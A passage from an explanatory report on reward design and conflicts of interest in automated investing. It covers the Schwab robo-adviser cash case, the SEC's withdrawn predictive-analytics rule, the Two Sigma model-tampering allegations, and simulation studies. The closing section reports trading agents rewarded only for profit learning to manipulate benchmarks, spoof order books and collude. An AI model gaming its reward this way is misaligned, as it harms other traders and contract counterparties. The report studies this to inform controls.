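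reward = average of the two gains − (φ / 2) × (difference in gains + difference in predicted later gains)²

The variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so the modeller can estimate it without knowing the average gain. In the two-period example, this reward correctly leads to a holding of 0.9. A simulator can replay the same moment to get a second outcome, but a real market gives only one.

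### Results in simulated markets

The controlled experiments used nine small markets, each with one risky asset and two regimes that the system could observe. The regimes had a 50%, 80% or 95% chance of continuing, and the system traded on 4, 12 or 24 dates. Gains tended to come when the market moved to the better regime or stayed in it longer, so current returns helped predict later ones. The researchers could calculate the right strategy in each market, but used it only for evaluation.

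They trained networks with and without the future term, giving both the same data and starting weights, and repeated the comparison with twenty random seeds. The policy distance measures how far the learned holdings are from the right ones across all dates. Adding the term reduced this distance by 59.2%, from 0.610 to 0.249, and reduced the largest one-step deviation gain by 81.4%, from 0.0032 to 0.0006.

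The researchers made the future term matter in these markets, so it isn't surprising that it helps. The more useful result is that extra data could not replace it. In a simpler version without neural networks, they increased the data from 128 to 8,192 samples for each date and regime. The distance fell from 1.44 to 0.16 with the future term, but only from 1.50 to 0.59 without it.

The researchers also tested the change with PPO, the training method RBC uses for Aiden, in two of the markets with ten seeds. The future term reduced the policy distance by a third, from 1.73 to 1.15, and halved the deviation gain, from 0.0235 to 0.0118. PPO still ended far from the right strategy, which fits the trouble Wong and Campajola had training their simulated broker with PPO. The training budgets differ too much to compare PPO fairly with the other networks.

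### Faithful rewards and investment performance

A system is faithful to a mandate if it makes the decisions that the client's preference implies, given the available forecasts. Investment performance is the financial outcome of the system's decisions. Wang, Ou and colleagues warn in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that judging a reward by the performance of the system trained on it confuses the quality of the reward with other influences.

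The historical part of the study by Tavakoli and colleagues separates the two. It covers 432 months of US industry returns, from January 1990 to December 2025, with the market divided into 10, 30 or 49 industries. Each month, a solver found the best portfolio under each reward, using the previous 120 months to forecast returns and risk. The solver optimized each portfolio for only one period ahead, and no system learned a strategy. Risk aversion was set at 5, trading costs were 0.1% of the amount traded, and borrowing and short selling were not allowed.

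When both risk and cost were calibrated, the reward reproduced the mandate's portfolio almost exactly in all 21 combinations of seven risk models and three sets of industries. The uncorrected shortcut missed it by 0.008 to 0.022, on a scale where two portfolios invested entirely in different industries are 1.41 apart. Ritter's defence of the shortcut therefore holds up fairly well for monthly industry returns. The choice of risk model could matter more. With 49 industries, switching to a model based on a single market factor moved the mandate's portfolio by 0.094, more than four times the shortcut's error.

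The faithful reward did not improve realised performance. With ten industries and the study's reference risk model, the results over the whole period were:

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Realised mean-variance value, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the mandate | 0.570 | −8.5 |
| Uncorrected shortcut | 0.573 | −7.2 |
| Minimum variance | 0.645 | 5.3 |

The minimum-variance portfolio minimises estimated risk without using return forecasts. It had the best realised mean-variance value of the three in all 21 cases, while the faithful reward stayed below the shortcut. A likely explanation is that average returns over the past ten years are poor forecasts. The faithful reward gives them full weight, whereas the shortcut's extra penalty on expected return reduces their influence.

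A firm that chose its reward by historical performance would have picked the shortcut over the faithful version here and changed the client's risk preference without telling anyone. If the forecasts are unreliable, the firm can improve them or discuss a more cautious mandate with the client.

### What an auditor would need

The researchers could use exact probabilities in the simulated markets, but an auditor of a real system would have to estimate them. The researchers therefore also tested a version of the method that uses only fresh data. They drew 786,432 new observations for each of twenty fixed strategies, which would take 65,536 years to collect as monthly data. The true maximum deviation gain averaged 0.0009. The first upper limits on this gain averaged 0.036, and the researchers then refined the method, which lowered the average to 0.0049.

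Even the refined upper limit may not settle whether a strategy is acceptable. Suppose a mandate allows a deviation gain of up to 0.001. The first strategy's true gain was 0.0005, which is acceptable, but its refined upper limit was 0.0050, so the auditor could not approve it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same strategy would pass. Tavakoli and colleagues stress that the tolerance has to be fixed before anyone looks at the audit results.

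The statistical guarantee assumes independent observations, which a single market history doesn't provide, and a strategy fixed before the audit, which excludes a system that keeps learning. It also assumes known limits on returns. The sequential method adds the assumptions that the system can observe the market's regime, that its trades don't move prices and that its holdings don't depend on the client's wealth. Aiden's orders can move prices, so the current method could not certify it. No one has yet tested the sequential method on a realistic market with many assets.

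The audit also assumes that the risk aversion in the mandate is correct. If the firm had written 5 for the client in the first example when the right value was 10, the correct holding would be 0.5. The audit would still approve 1.0 and reject the uncorrected shortcut, which happens to produce 0.5.

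## Schwab's automated adviser: the firm's revenue and the client's cash allocation

Auditors can compare a portfolio only with its written mandate, and the firm that writes the mandate may earn more from some versions than from others. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated investment service the US broker Charles Schwab opened in 2015, keeps part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's own bank lends out. In June 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled clients about this cash. According to the SEC, people had set the cash levels in advance, so the case concerns a human choice rather than a strategy that a system learned.

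### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser is a service that uses software to choose and manage a client's portfolio, usually after the client fills in an online questionnaire. Charles Schwab says in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) that it recommends a portfolio based on a client's goals, time horizon and risk profile.

An invented robo-adviser shows the steps. It asks when the client will need the money and what she would do after a 20% loss, and gives each answer up to 10 points. A client who won't need the money for 25 years gets 10 points for the first answer. She would sell after a loss, so she gets 2 for the second. The software turns the points into a risk score and looks up the matching portfolio:

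| Risk score | Stocks | Bonds | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| 9 | 85% | 9% | 6% |

If the software averages the points, her score is 6 and she holds 54% in stocks. If it takes the lower of the two, because a long horizon doesn't help someone who sells in a panic, her score is 2 and she holds 20%. The score is a proxy for her risk aversion, the φ in the mean-variance formula, and she has no say in how the firm calculates it.

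The client also does not choose the questions, the model portfolios or the forecasts behind them. Schwab's portfolios contain up to 20 asset classes, including cash, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Income*. The client can accept the recommended portfolio or swap up to three of its exchange-traded funds for others that Schwab offers, according to MyBankTracker's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolio 2026 Review* (2026).

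Charles Schwab deposits the portfolio's cash at its own bank. The cash share depends on the client's risk profile, so it is hard for a client to object to the cash alone. In the hypothetical table, a client who wants 6% in cash instead of 10% has to claim a much higher tolerance for risk, and then gets 85% in stocks.

The software also rebalances, trading to bring each asset back to its set share. Suppose a client has $100,000, with 10% in cash, and the other investments rise by 20%. Ignoring interest, the portfolio is now worth $118,000, so the software sells $1,800 of investments to raise the cash from $10,000 to $11,800. The bank's deposits grow with the client's portfolio without anyone making a new decision.

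### What the SEC alleged

The charges cover March 2015 to November 2018. In its required disclosures, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service would seek optimal returns. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory fees and hidden fees, but didn't mention this cost.

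Schwab moved the clients' cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposal for new rules, Schwab had allegedly set the cash allocations in advance, at levels that guaranteed its affiliate a certain amount of revenue. The allocations were higher than at other services because clients paid no fee.

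The firm's revenue thus constrained the portfolio, so even a very good forecast for bonds would not have reduced the cash allocation. The software did what Schwab wanted, so its objective was correctly specified for the firm, though it may well have been misspecified for the client.

Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the cash level was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in disgorged gains and interest, plus a civil penalty of $135 million. They also accepted a censure, an order not to violate the antifraud provisions again, and a requirement to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosure and advertising policies. Charles Schwab gives the total as $186.5 million, payable into a fund for affected investors.

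The subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the findings. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for 186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a class action by clients over the service six days before the settlement.

Schwab defended the product by calling cash a key component of any sound strategy through different market cycles. It said that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold part of their money in cash. It also said that it does not hide the revenue it earns, and that the SEC's order acknowledges that Schwab had addressed the disclosure problems years earlier. This is a reasonable defence of holding some cash, but it doesn't explain why the right amount for a client would depend on the bank's revenue.

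### What a 10% cash holding costs

The cost depends on what the client would otherwise own. Suppose that stocks return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 15%, that bonds return 5% with a standard deviation of 5%, and that the two move independently. Cash earns 3.21%, the rate that clients have received since June 2026 according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. The other returns are assumptions. For a client with $100,000, the figures to the nearest $10 are:

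| Portfolio | Stocks | Bonds | Cash | Average yearly gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash | 60% | 40% | 0% | $6,800 | 9.2% |
| Cash taken from both | 54% | 36% | 10% | $6,440 | 8.3% |
| Cash with unchanged risk | 60.7% | 29.3% | 10% | $6,640 | 9.2% |

Taking the cash from stocks and bonds in proportion costs the client $360 a year on average but makes the portfolio safer. If stocks fell by 20% and bonds returned nothing, she would lose about $10,480 instead of $12,000. If the portfolio's risk is kept the same, the cash replaces bonds and she holds slightly more in stocks. She then gives up $160 a year for no extra safety, which is the kind of loss the SEC alleged.

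If the bank earns 4.5% on the $10,000, another assumption, it keeps about $130 a year before its own costs.

A competing service might charge a fee of 0.25%, or $250 a year, and hold no cash. On these figures, the client does better with Schwab's cash at the same level of risk. But if the bank paid only 0.5% on deposits and everything else stayed the same, the cash would cost her about $430 a year and bring the bank $400, and the service with the fee would be the better deal. The interest rate therefore matters as much as the cash share, and the client sets neither of them. Charles Schwab warns that both the rate and the method for setting it may change.

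Cautious clients have a better reason to hold cash. The most cautious portfolio in the invented questionnaire has 20% in cash and a standard deviation of 4.2%. With the assumed returns, the best portfolio at that level of risk would hold about 18% in cash anyway, so the bank's interest hardly conflicts with the client's. The conflict is greatest for a client who accepts more risk and would otherwise hold no cash.

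The Daily Upside's *Schwab Becomes Latest Brokerage to Scrap Robo Service* reports that Schwab is closing a premium version with human advisers but keeping the basic service, which still charges no fee and holds around 10% in cash. NerdWallet, in *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026* (2026), puts the cash allocation at 6% to nearly 22.5% and considers the upper end sensible for conservative investors.

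### The SEC's attempt to regulate the objective

The SEC penalized Schwab for what it told clients. In July 2023 the agency proposed regulating the technology itself, citing the Schwab case as an example. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to check whether the software they used with investors put the firm's interests first, and to fix the problem if it did.

The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. This included neural networks, large language models and even a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend a mix of assets. It excluded a web page that only displayed an account balance and a chatbot that reset passwords.

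For such technology, a conflict of interest existed as soon as it took any interest of the firm into account, however small the weight. Many systems choose the option with the highest score, and a score with a conflict might look like this:

score = value to the client + k × revenue to the firm

Under the SEC's proposal, a firm had to examine any k other than zero as a conflict, but had to act only if the result put its interests ahead of the investor's. One of the SEC's examples is a model that shows an adviser both the client's likely return and the performance fee the adviser would earn. The adviser need not change anything if the client gets an equally good outcome with or without the fee in the model, but has to fix the problem if the model rejects investments that are good for clients because the fee would be too low. The proposal also covered the private interests of a firm's employees,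 such as those at issue in the case of the hedge fund Two Sigma.

The firm could eliminate a harmful conflict, for instance by not giving a robo-adviser data on which funds were the firm's own. Replacing revenue with a proxy for it would not have counted. The firm could also neutralise the conflict by giving more weight to factors that favour the investor, such as low costs.

Weighing the client's costs against the firm's revenue at a fixed rate can neutralise a conflict of interest for one pair of funds and fail for another. In an invented example, a firm's own fund costs the client 0.30% a year and earns the firm 0.25%, while a rival fund with the same investments costs 0.10% and earns the firm nothing. If the software subtracts the client's cost from the firm's revenue, the firm's fund scores −0.05 and the rival −0.10, so the client gets the more expensive fund. Doubling the weight on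 cost changes the scores to −0.35 and −0.20, and the client gets the cheaper one. But if the firm's fund cost 0.15% and still earned the firm 0.25%, it would score −0.05 even with the doubled weight, against −0.20 for the rival, and the client would again get the more expensive fund. It would be safer to let revenue decide only between funds that are equally good for the client.

The SEC suggested running the software with and without the firm's interest and comparing the results, though it did not require a particular test. This would be easy for a service like Schwab's. If the portfolio holds 10% in cash with the revenue requirement and none without it, the difference is due to the firm's interest.

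Systems that learn are harder to test, because they can favour the firm without anyone intending it. The SEC gave the example of an algorithm whose data include current, lower costs for the firm's own funds but outdated, higher costs for competitors' identical funds. It would recommend the firm's funds even though revenue was not part of its objective. A model can also drift towards recommendations that are more profitable for the firm as new data arrive. Firms would therefore have had to test the technology before first using it, before implementing any material change, and periodically. If a firm could not tell whether a system put the firm's interests first, the SEC expected the firm to treat the conflict as harmful and eliminate or neutralise it.

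### Objections and withdrawal

The SEC's commissioners approved the proposal three to two. ICI, the trade association of US investment funds, called it broad and noted that it set essentially identical standards for advisers and brokers, whose duties differ under existing law. The law firm Sidley wrote in *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* that the proposal's definition went well beyond what most people would call predictive data analytics. Crovitz (2023), a lawyer at Stradley Ronon, expected firms to face onerous and sometimes impractical reviews of their technology.

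These objections have some force when a firm uses a language model, because it cannot check every document in the model's training data for bias towards its own products. The SEC itself asked whether to exempt a system trained on all the books in English. The objections are much weaker for a service like Schwab's, where the firm benefits from a cash percentage that somebody at the firm chose.

In a joint letter covered in InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*, several trade associations said they expected the proposed SEC rule to speed up the move from brokerage to advisory services. They also said that almost all small investors get their advice from brokers. Consumer groups supported the proposal.

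The deepest disagreement was about disclosure. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* notes that US regulation of these conflicts has centred on disclosure. The trading app Robinhood had already defended that approach in 2021, telling the SEC that investors can navigate conflicts when firms disclose them adequately. The SEC argued that disclosure might not work for complex software that interacts with many investors and adapts to each one. An accurate description would be long and technical, and firms would have to keep updating it.

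The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with a batch of others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future action in these areas would start with a new proposed rule. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda* links the withdrawals to the Trump administration's freeze on new regulation in January 2025.

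### The remaining duties and the limits of disclosure

In December 2026 clients therefore still depend mainly on two older duties. Investment advisers, including robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest and not to put their own interest first. They must eliminate conflicts of interest or at least disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers who make recommendations to retail customers to have policies for identifying conflicts and for disclosing, mitigating or eliminating them.

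The proposal would have closed a gap in the older duties. A trading app can encourage customers to trade more often, through notifications or game-like features, without recommending any particular investment. Robinhood argued in 2021 that Regulation Best Interest does not apply to its self-directed service. General rules against fraud still apply, but they don't require a firm to test what its software optimises.

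Schwab's current disclosures are more open than the ones in the SEC's case. The firm now tells clients that it earns income from their cash, that some alternatives to its deposit pay a higher yield, and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions". The SEC had alleged that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash lowering performance under most conditions.

For a fixed cash share, disclosure could be enough if it showed the client in the example that the cash costs her about $160 a year at the same risk, that the bank earns about $130 from it, and how much cash the firm would recommend if it earned nothing from the cash. She could then compare the service with one that charges $250. She couldn't make that comparison from a general statement that the firm earns income from cash.

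A learned strategy is harder to disclose, because the firm may not know in advance which clients the strategy will steer towards profitable products, or by how much. Under the SEC's 2023 interpretation of the existing fiduciary duty, an adviser that cannot explain a conflict well enough for clients to give informed consent has to mitigate the conflict.

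## Two Sigma: a researcher who changed model parameters

An adviser can disclose only the conflicts it knows about, and management may not know what an employee has done to the firm's models. Levine reported in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023) that by October 2023 Two Sigma Investments, a New York hedge fund manager, had told clients that a researcher adjusted its investment models without authorisation to increase his pay. US authorities later charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud. If their account is right, one employee's pursuit of a bonus influenced trades for almost two years, while clients and management believed the firm was following its intended strategies.

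Two Sigma's models use data to forecast prices. The authorities say that Wu changed the models' settings himself, and nobody alleges that a system learned the behaviour at issue.

### Two forecasts and one parameter

Two Sigma uses many models to predict how securities will perform. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, writes that new models must complement the existing predictions rather than duplicate them. A duplicate adds no information, and a firm that counts it as a separate prediction will bet too much on the same pattern.

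A modeller can meet such a requirement by subtracting whatever the existing forecasts already contain. A decorrelation parameter, d, controls how much to subtract. With a single existing forecast, the simplest version is

new model's forecast = raw forecast − d × existing forecast

In an invented example, a firm's existing model forecasts a share's return tomorrow. This forecast, A, is equally likely to be +3 or −3 basis points. A researcher finds a second, independent pattern, N, which raises or lowers the expected return by 1 basis point. The new model's raw forecast includes both patterns, so it equals A + N, which is also the share's true expected return. The firm adds the two models' forecasts and holds $1 million of the share for every basis point of the total, betting on a fall if the total is negative.

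| d | New model's forecast | Correlation with A | New model's average daily profit if traded alone | Total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 0 | $100 | A + N |
| 0.9 | 0.1A + N | 0.29 | $190 | 1.1A + N |
| 0 | A + N | 0.95 | $1,000 | 2A + N |

Suppose the firm approves the model with d set to 1 and the researcher then changes it to 0. The model now looks ten times as profitable, but the extra $900 comes from a pattern the firm already had. The firm also counts that pattern twice. On a day when A is +3 and N is −1, it should hold $2 million of the share but holds $5 million. If the share falls by 1%, the firm loses $50,000 instead of $20,000.

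According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told Two Sigma that his models produced unique forecasts, while his undisclosed changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other models. Stempel reports that the firm allegedly used the models more because it believed they were sufficiently different.

A firm could protect its trades by regularly re-estimating how much weight to give each forecast. In the example, with d at 0, the best weights are 0 for the existing model and 1 for the new one, which brings the total back to A + N. But the new model would then seem to account for the whole total, so the researcher might still get the credit.

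### Gains, losses and a $23.5 million year

The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. As a result, Two Sigma allegedly bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

Some funds gained a total of about $450 million that they would not otherwise have earned, while others lost about $170 million. According to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), the winners included funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. Levine pointed out that the gains exceeded the losses, but the $280 million difference did not help the clients who lost money, and it doesn't show that the changes improved the models. In the example, a doubled bet on A pays twice as much whenever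 A is right, but the client has still taken a risk that nobody agreed to.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, the amount the SEC describes in its complaint as the minimum harm.

Wu's pay rose much faster than ordinary progress would suggest. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that, by his own account, he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. The authorities put his 2022 earnings at $23.5 million. Stempel lists $17.8 million in cash bonuses and $8 million in performance grants for 2021 and 2022 together, so incentive pay made up nearly all of his income in those two years.

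A modeller's bonus formula works much like a reward in reinforcement learning, and it can be just as poor a proxy. The modeller in the example has a strong incentive to lower d if the firm pays a share of each model's stand-alone profit.

Paying for the increase in the firm's total profit wouldn't help here. The firm earns $900 a day with the existing model alone, $1,000 when it adds the approved version of the new model, and $1,900 when it adds the altered version instead. The altered version still seems to add ten times as much profit, $1,000 a day instead of $100, because the firm is making larger bets.

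Dividing profit by the typical size of the position, measured by its standard deviation, removes the incentive. The firm then earns $300 per $1 million with the existing model alone, $316 with the approved version and $312 with the altered one. Setting d to 0 therefore lowers the modeller's apparent contribution from $16 to $12. This measure works in the example because the risk comes almost entirely from the size of the position. With many shares and funds, it would be harder to calculate, and a modeller might find another way to exploit it.

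A firm that defers more of a bonus for several years can also cancel more of it if a model turns out to differ from the one it approved. Two Sigma cancelled Wu's $8 million in grants after it uncovered the changes, but by September 2025 it had not recovered the $17.8 million in cash.

### What the authorities have established

The SEC acted first against the firm, finding in January 2025 that Two Sigma had known about weaknesses in its controls for years and had failed to fix them. Two of the firm's companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. No court has tested these findings, and Wu did not agree to them.

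The case against Wu himself consists of allegations. On 11 September 2025 the SEC filed a civil complaint, and prosecutors unsealed an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC is asking the court to make Wu give up his gains with interest and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working with investment advisers. The government is also seeking his Manhattan apartment.

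*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes Wu as a fugitive. There appears to be no public report since then of an arrest, plea, trial or judgment in either case.

Two Sigma's own statements go further than its settlement with the SEC. In 2023 the firm told clients that a researcher, whom it did not name, had made unauthorised changes and caused losses.

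Wu identified himself as that researcher in a December 2023 court petition but denied responsibility for the losses. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers who had designed models commonly changed them without approval. He asked the court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked to investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation. That case ended in 2024, according to the West Side Spirit.

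Wu's claim about common practice is self-serving, but it fits the SEC's findings about the firm's controls quite well. If it is true, changing parameters without approval would be weak evidence of fraud. Two other allegations would then matter more, because both are hard to explain as routine updates. Prosecutors say that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. They also say that after the firm uncovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

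### A database that many employees could change

Two Sigma had an approval process, and Wu's models had passed it. But the firm stored some models' parameters in a database, and according to the SEC, many employees had unrestricted access to it. A researcher could therefore change how an approved model behaved without submitting a new one.

Staff warned Two Sigma about this access, and the SEC found that the firm waited four years to address the problem. If the weakness lasted until the firm discovered the changes in 2023, the warnings date from about 2019, roughly two years before the first change the SEC attributes to Wu. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* describes altered models that mimicked the firm's other successful models. Nobody could have altered them this way if the firm had restricted the database in time.

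It is less clear why the firm waited. Its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, had fallen out so badly that Two Sigma reported the dispute as a material risk. In a March 2023 regulatory filing, the firm acknowledged that the tensions were affecting employees' ability to carry out important research, engineering and business projects. Wu blamed the feud for the weak controls, but he had an obvious interest in doing so. The filing's warning is too general to show that the feud delayed this repair.

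The delay may have a more ordinary explanation. Restricting access slows down all the researchers who have good reasons to adjust parameters, and the benefit is invisible until somebody misuses the database. The SEC did not accept any reason for delay. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of the SEC's enforcement division, said in remarks carried by Investment Executive.

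### Which controls would have caught the changes

The most direct control is to require a second person's approval for every change to a released model. If the database had enforced this, Wu would have had to explain each new parameter or deceive a colleague. Deception might have worked if the approver had relied on Wu's own tests, because Wu could have chosen misleading data. The approver should therefore run the tests independently, on data the modeller did not select. Even then, someone who approves dozens of harmless updates a week may not check the next one closely.

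A change log records who changed which parameter, when, and the old and new values. It does not prevent changes, and it helps only if somebody reads it. If researchers really did alter their models without approval all the time, Wu's changes might not have stood out. A log is most useful once an investigation has begun. If Wu could not edit it, the log would have preserved the original values and exposed any later attempt to hide the changes.

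Software can also compare the approved version of a model with the one that is running. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of each, which changes if even one parameter does. A daily comparison would have revealed a change from 1 to 0.9 by the next day, and the firm could have stopped using the model until someone explained the difference. The fingerprint has to cover the parameters as well as the code, because if a firm keeps parameters in a separate database, a check of the code alone would miss the change.

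This comparison assumes that the approved version was sound. If Wu misled the firm with his tests before release, as prosecutors allege, the running version could match the approved one and still be a bad model. A model can also become a duplicate without any change to its parameters if the firm later adds others that use the same pattern.

If a system keeps learning, as RBC's Aiden may, its fingerprint changes with every update. A firm could instead run the approved and current versions on the same past data and set a limit on how far their decisions may differ. But a limit loose enough to allow useful learning will also allow some harmful changes.

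The models' output revealed the changes at Two Sigma. Stempel reports that in 2023 employees noticed higher correlations than they expected between Wu's models and others, which led to an investigation. By then, more than a year had passed since the first alleged change. Monitoring correlations can detect duplication whatever the cause, including honest mistakes. But somebody has to decide how much correlation is too much, and models can move together for innocent reasons.

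Small changes can stay below such a limit. Suppose the firm in the invented example investigates any new model whose correlation with the existing forecast exceeds 0.3. If a researcher lowers d from 1 to 0.9, the correlation is only 0.29, but the model's stand-alone profit still rises by 90%. If fourteen new models, each with its own independent pattern as strong as N, all had d set to 0.9, each would pass. Together they would add 1.4A to the total forecast, so the firm would bet 2.4 times as much on the existing pattern as it intended. To catch this, the firm would have to check the combined forecast as well as the individual models.

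## Trading agents rewarded only for profit: manipulation and collusion in simulated markets

Jian Wu, the Two Sigma researcher, allegedly raised his bonus by changing models that the firm had approved. A system that learns its own trading strategy might find a harmful way to raise its reward without anyone changing a parameter. Researchers study this in simulated markets, where they know every agent's reward and can measure who gains and who loses. Some agents in these markets have learned to mislead other traders and others have learned to compete less, though nobody told them to. The evidence from real markets is thinner. It shows that people manipulate prices and that traders react to lopsided order books, but not that a live algorithm has taught itself to exploit those reactions.

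### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

Many financial contracts pay an amount that depends on a benchmark, so whoever holds one can profit by moving the benchmark. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) built a simulated market to find out who loses money when this happens. They cite real cases, including one in which US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates.

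The simulated market trades one security for 10,000 time steps. Ten background traders and one potential manipulator each arrive at random, about fifty times. On each visit, a trader cancels any unfilled order and offers to buy or sell one unit. No trader can own or owe more than ten units. The background traders estimate the security's final value, which averages about 100,000, adjust it for their private reasons to own the security, and ask for a random profit margin of up to 1,000. When trading ends, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades becomes the benchmark.

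The manipulator also has a position in the benchmark, so its payoff has two parts:

payoff = gains from trading + position × benchmark

The position is 40 or −40, which is four times the most it can hold in the security itself.

In this first study, Shearer and colleagues hand-coded the manipulation. The manipulator followed the background traders' rule but shifted its prices by a fixed amount in whichever direction helped its position. The researchers let it choose among shifts of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, and looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching. In every market setting, they found such a combination in which the manipulator chose 2,500.

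The shift reduced the agent's gains from trading, but the agent earned more than that back on its benchmark position. The background traders also gained, because the agent paid them too much or charged them too little, so they had no reason to stop the manipulation. The losses fell on people outside the market who held the other side of the benchmark position.

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added manipulative strategies that a neural network learned through reinforcement learning. They report the same pattern of lower gains from trading and a much larger gain on the benchmark.

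An agent can learn to behave this way without any concept of manipulation, as long as its reward includes the position. In an invented example, other traders exchange 30 shares at $100, which is what the shares are worth. The agent then buys 10 more at $103, losing $30 but raising the VWAP from $100 to $100.75. If it holds a contract that pays $100 for every dollar the VWAP rises, it gains $75 on the contract and makes a net profit of $45. The sellers gain $30, and the other party to the contract loses $75.

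If the other traders' prices stay the same, the general rule is

net profit = loss on the trades × (contract size / total volume − 1)

The manipulation is profitable here because the contract size of 100 exceeds the total volume of 40. It would not be profitable with a contract smaller than 40, unless the agent's bids also raised the prices that others trade at. If those prices rose by $0.50, a contract of 40 would gain $45 against the same $30 loss.

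Two remedies follow from the rule. Whoever runs the benchmark can average over a longer window with more trading, which makes the benchmark more expensive to move. The firm can also leave the benchmark position out of the trading system's reward, which removes the reason to overpay. The second remedy costs little, but a firm could easily overlook it when telling a system to maximise the profit of the whole business, contracts included.

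### A market maker's tolerance for inventory

A reward made up only of trading profit and an ordinary penalty for risk can also lead to manipulation. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, asks whether a learning algorithm that makes a market maker's decisions will learn spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand.

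Spoofing works because traders watch the balance of the order book:

imbalance = (shares bid for − shares offered) / (shares bid for + shares offered)

Both quantities count only orders at the best prices. With 400 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. A new order to buy 1,200 shares raises it to 0.6, and García Arenas calls anything above one third buy-heavy. Other traders tend to take a buy-heavy book as a sign that the price will rise, and hurry to buy. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, a limit order to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 47.8% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was balanced, and 58.2% when it was buy-heavy. A market maker that wants to sell can therefore make its sell order more likely to trade by first placing a large order to buy.

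At each step the algorithm's reward is

reward = change in wealth − c × (shares held)²

where a person chooses c, the aversion to holding inventory. The algorithm can place a small or a large limit order on either side, trade immediately at the market price, or do nothing. Any limit order that has not traded expires before the next step.

None of these actions is manipulative on its own, but in García Arenas's model the sequence is. A system that needs to sell shares places a large buy order, then offers its shares once buy orders outweigh sell orders in the book. This result is more informative than an earlier one because *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a spoofer as a reinforcement learner but put the manipulative trades on its list of actions by hand.

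The large buy order is risky because somebody may sell to the system before the order expires. A system that held one share would then hold two, and its penalty would rise from c to 4c. The order is worthwhile only if c is low enough that the better chance of a sale outweighs this risk.

García Arenas works out how the best action depends on c. When c is very high, a system that holds shares does best to sell immediately at the market price. As c falls, the best action becomes offering one share at a limit price, then offering a large number, and then placing the large buy order that can begin a manipulation. At the lowest values, the best action may be to buy more shares, because extra inventory hardly matters. Across all states, a market maker that tolerates more inventory risk does best by manipulating more often.

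The value of c helps determine whether the system learns to mislead other traders, though lowering it looks like a routine business decision unrelated to deception. A trading manager might lower c to earn the gap between buying and selling prices more often, and a risk officer would probably check only whether the firm can afford larger inventories.

The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of this kind, however it learns. García Arenas tested the conditions on six Nasdaq stocks, including Apple and Microsoft, and found that each had a range of c in which the best strategy manipulates the order book. The calculation uses real market data to predict what an algorithm would learn, but it doesn't show what any firm's algorithm did.

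A narrower gap between buying and selling prices shrinks the range of c that leads to manipulation, and with no gap the range disappears. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found in a separate simulation that spoofing was much less profitable in highly liquid markets.

### Training the spoofing away

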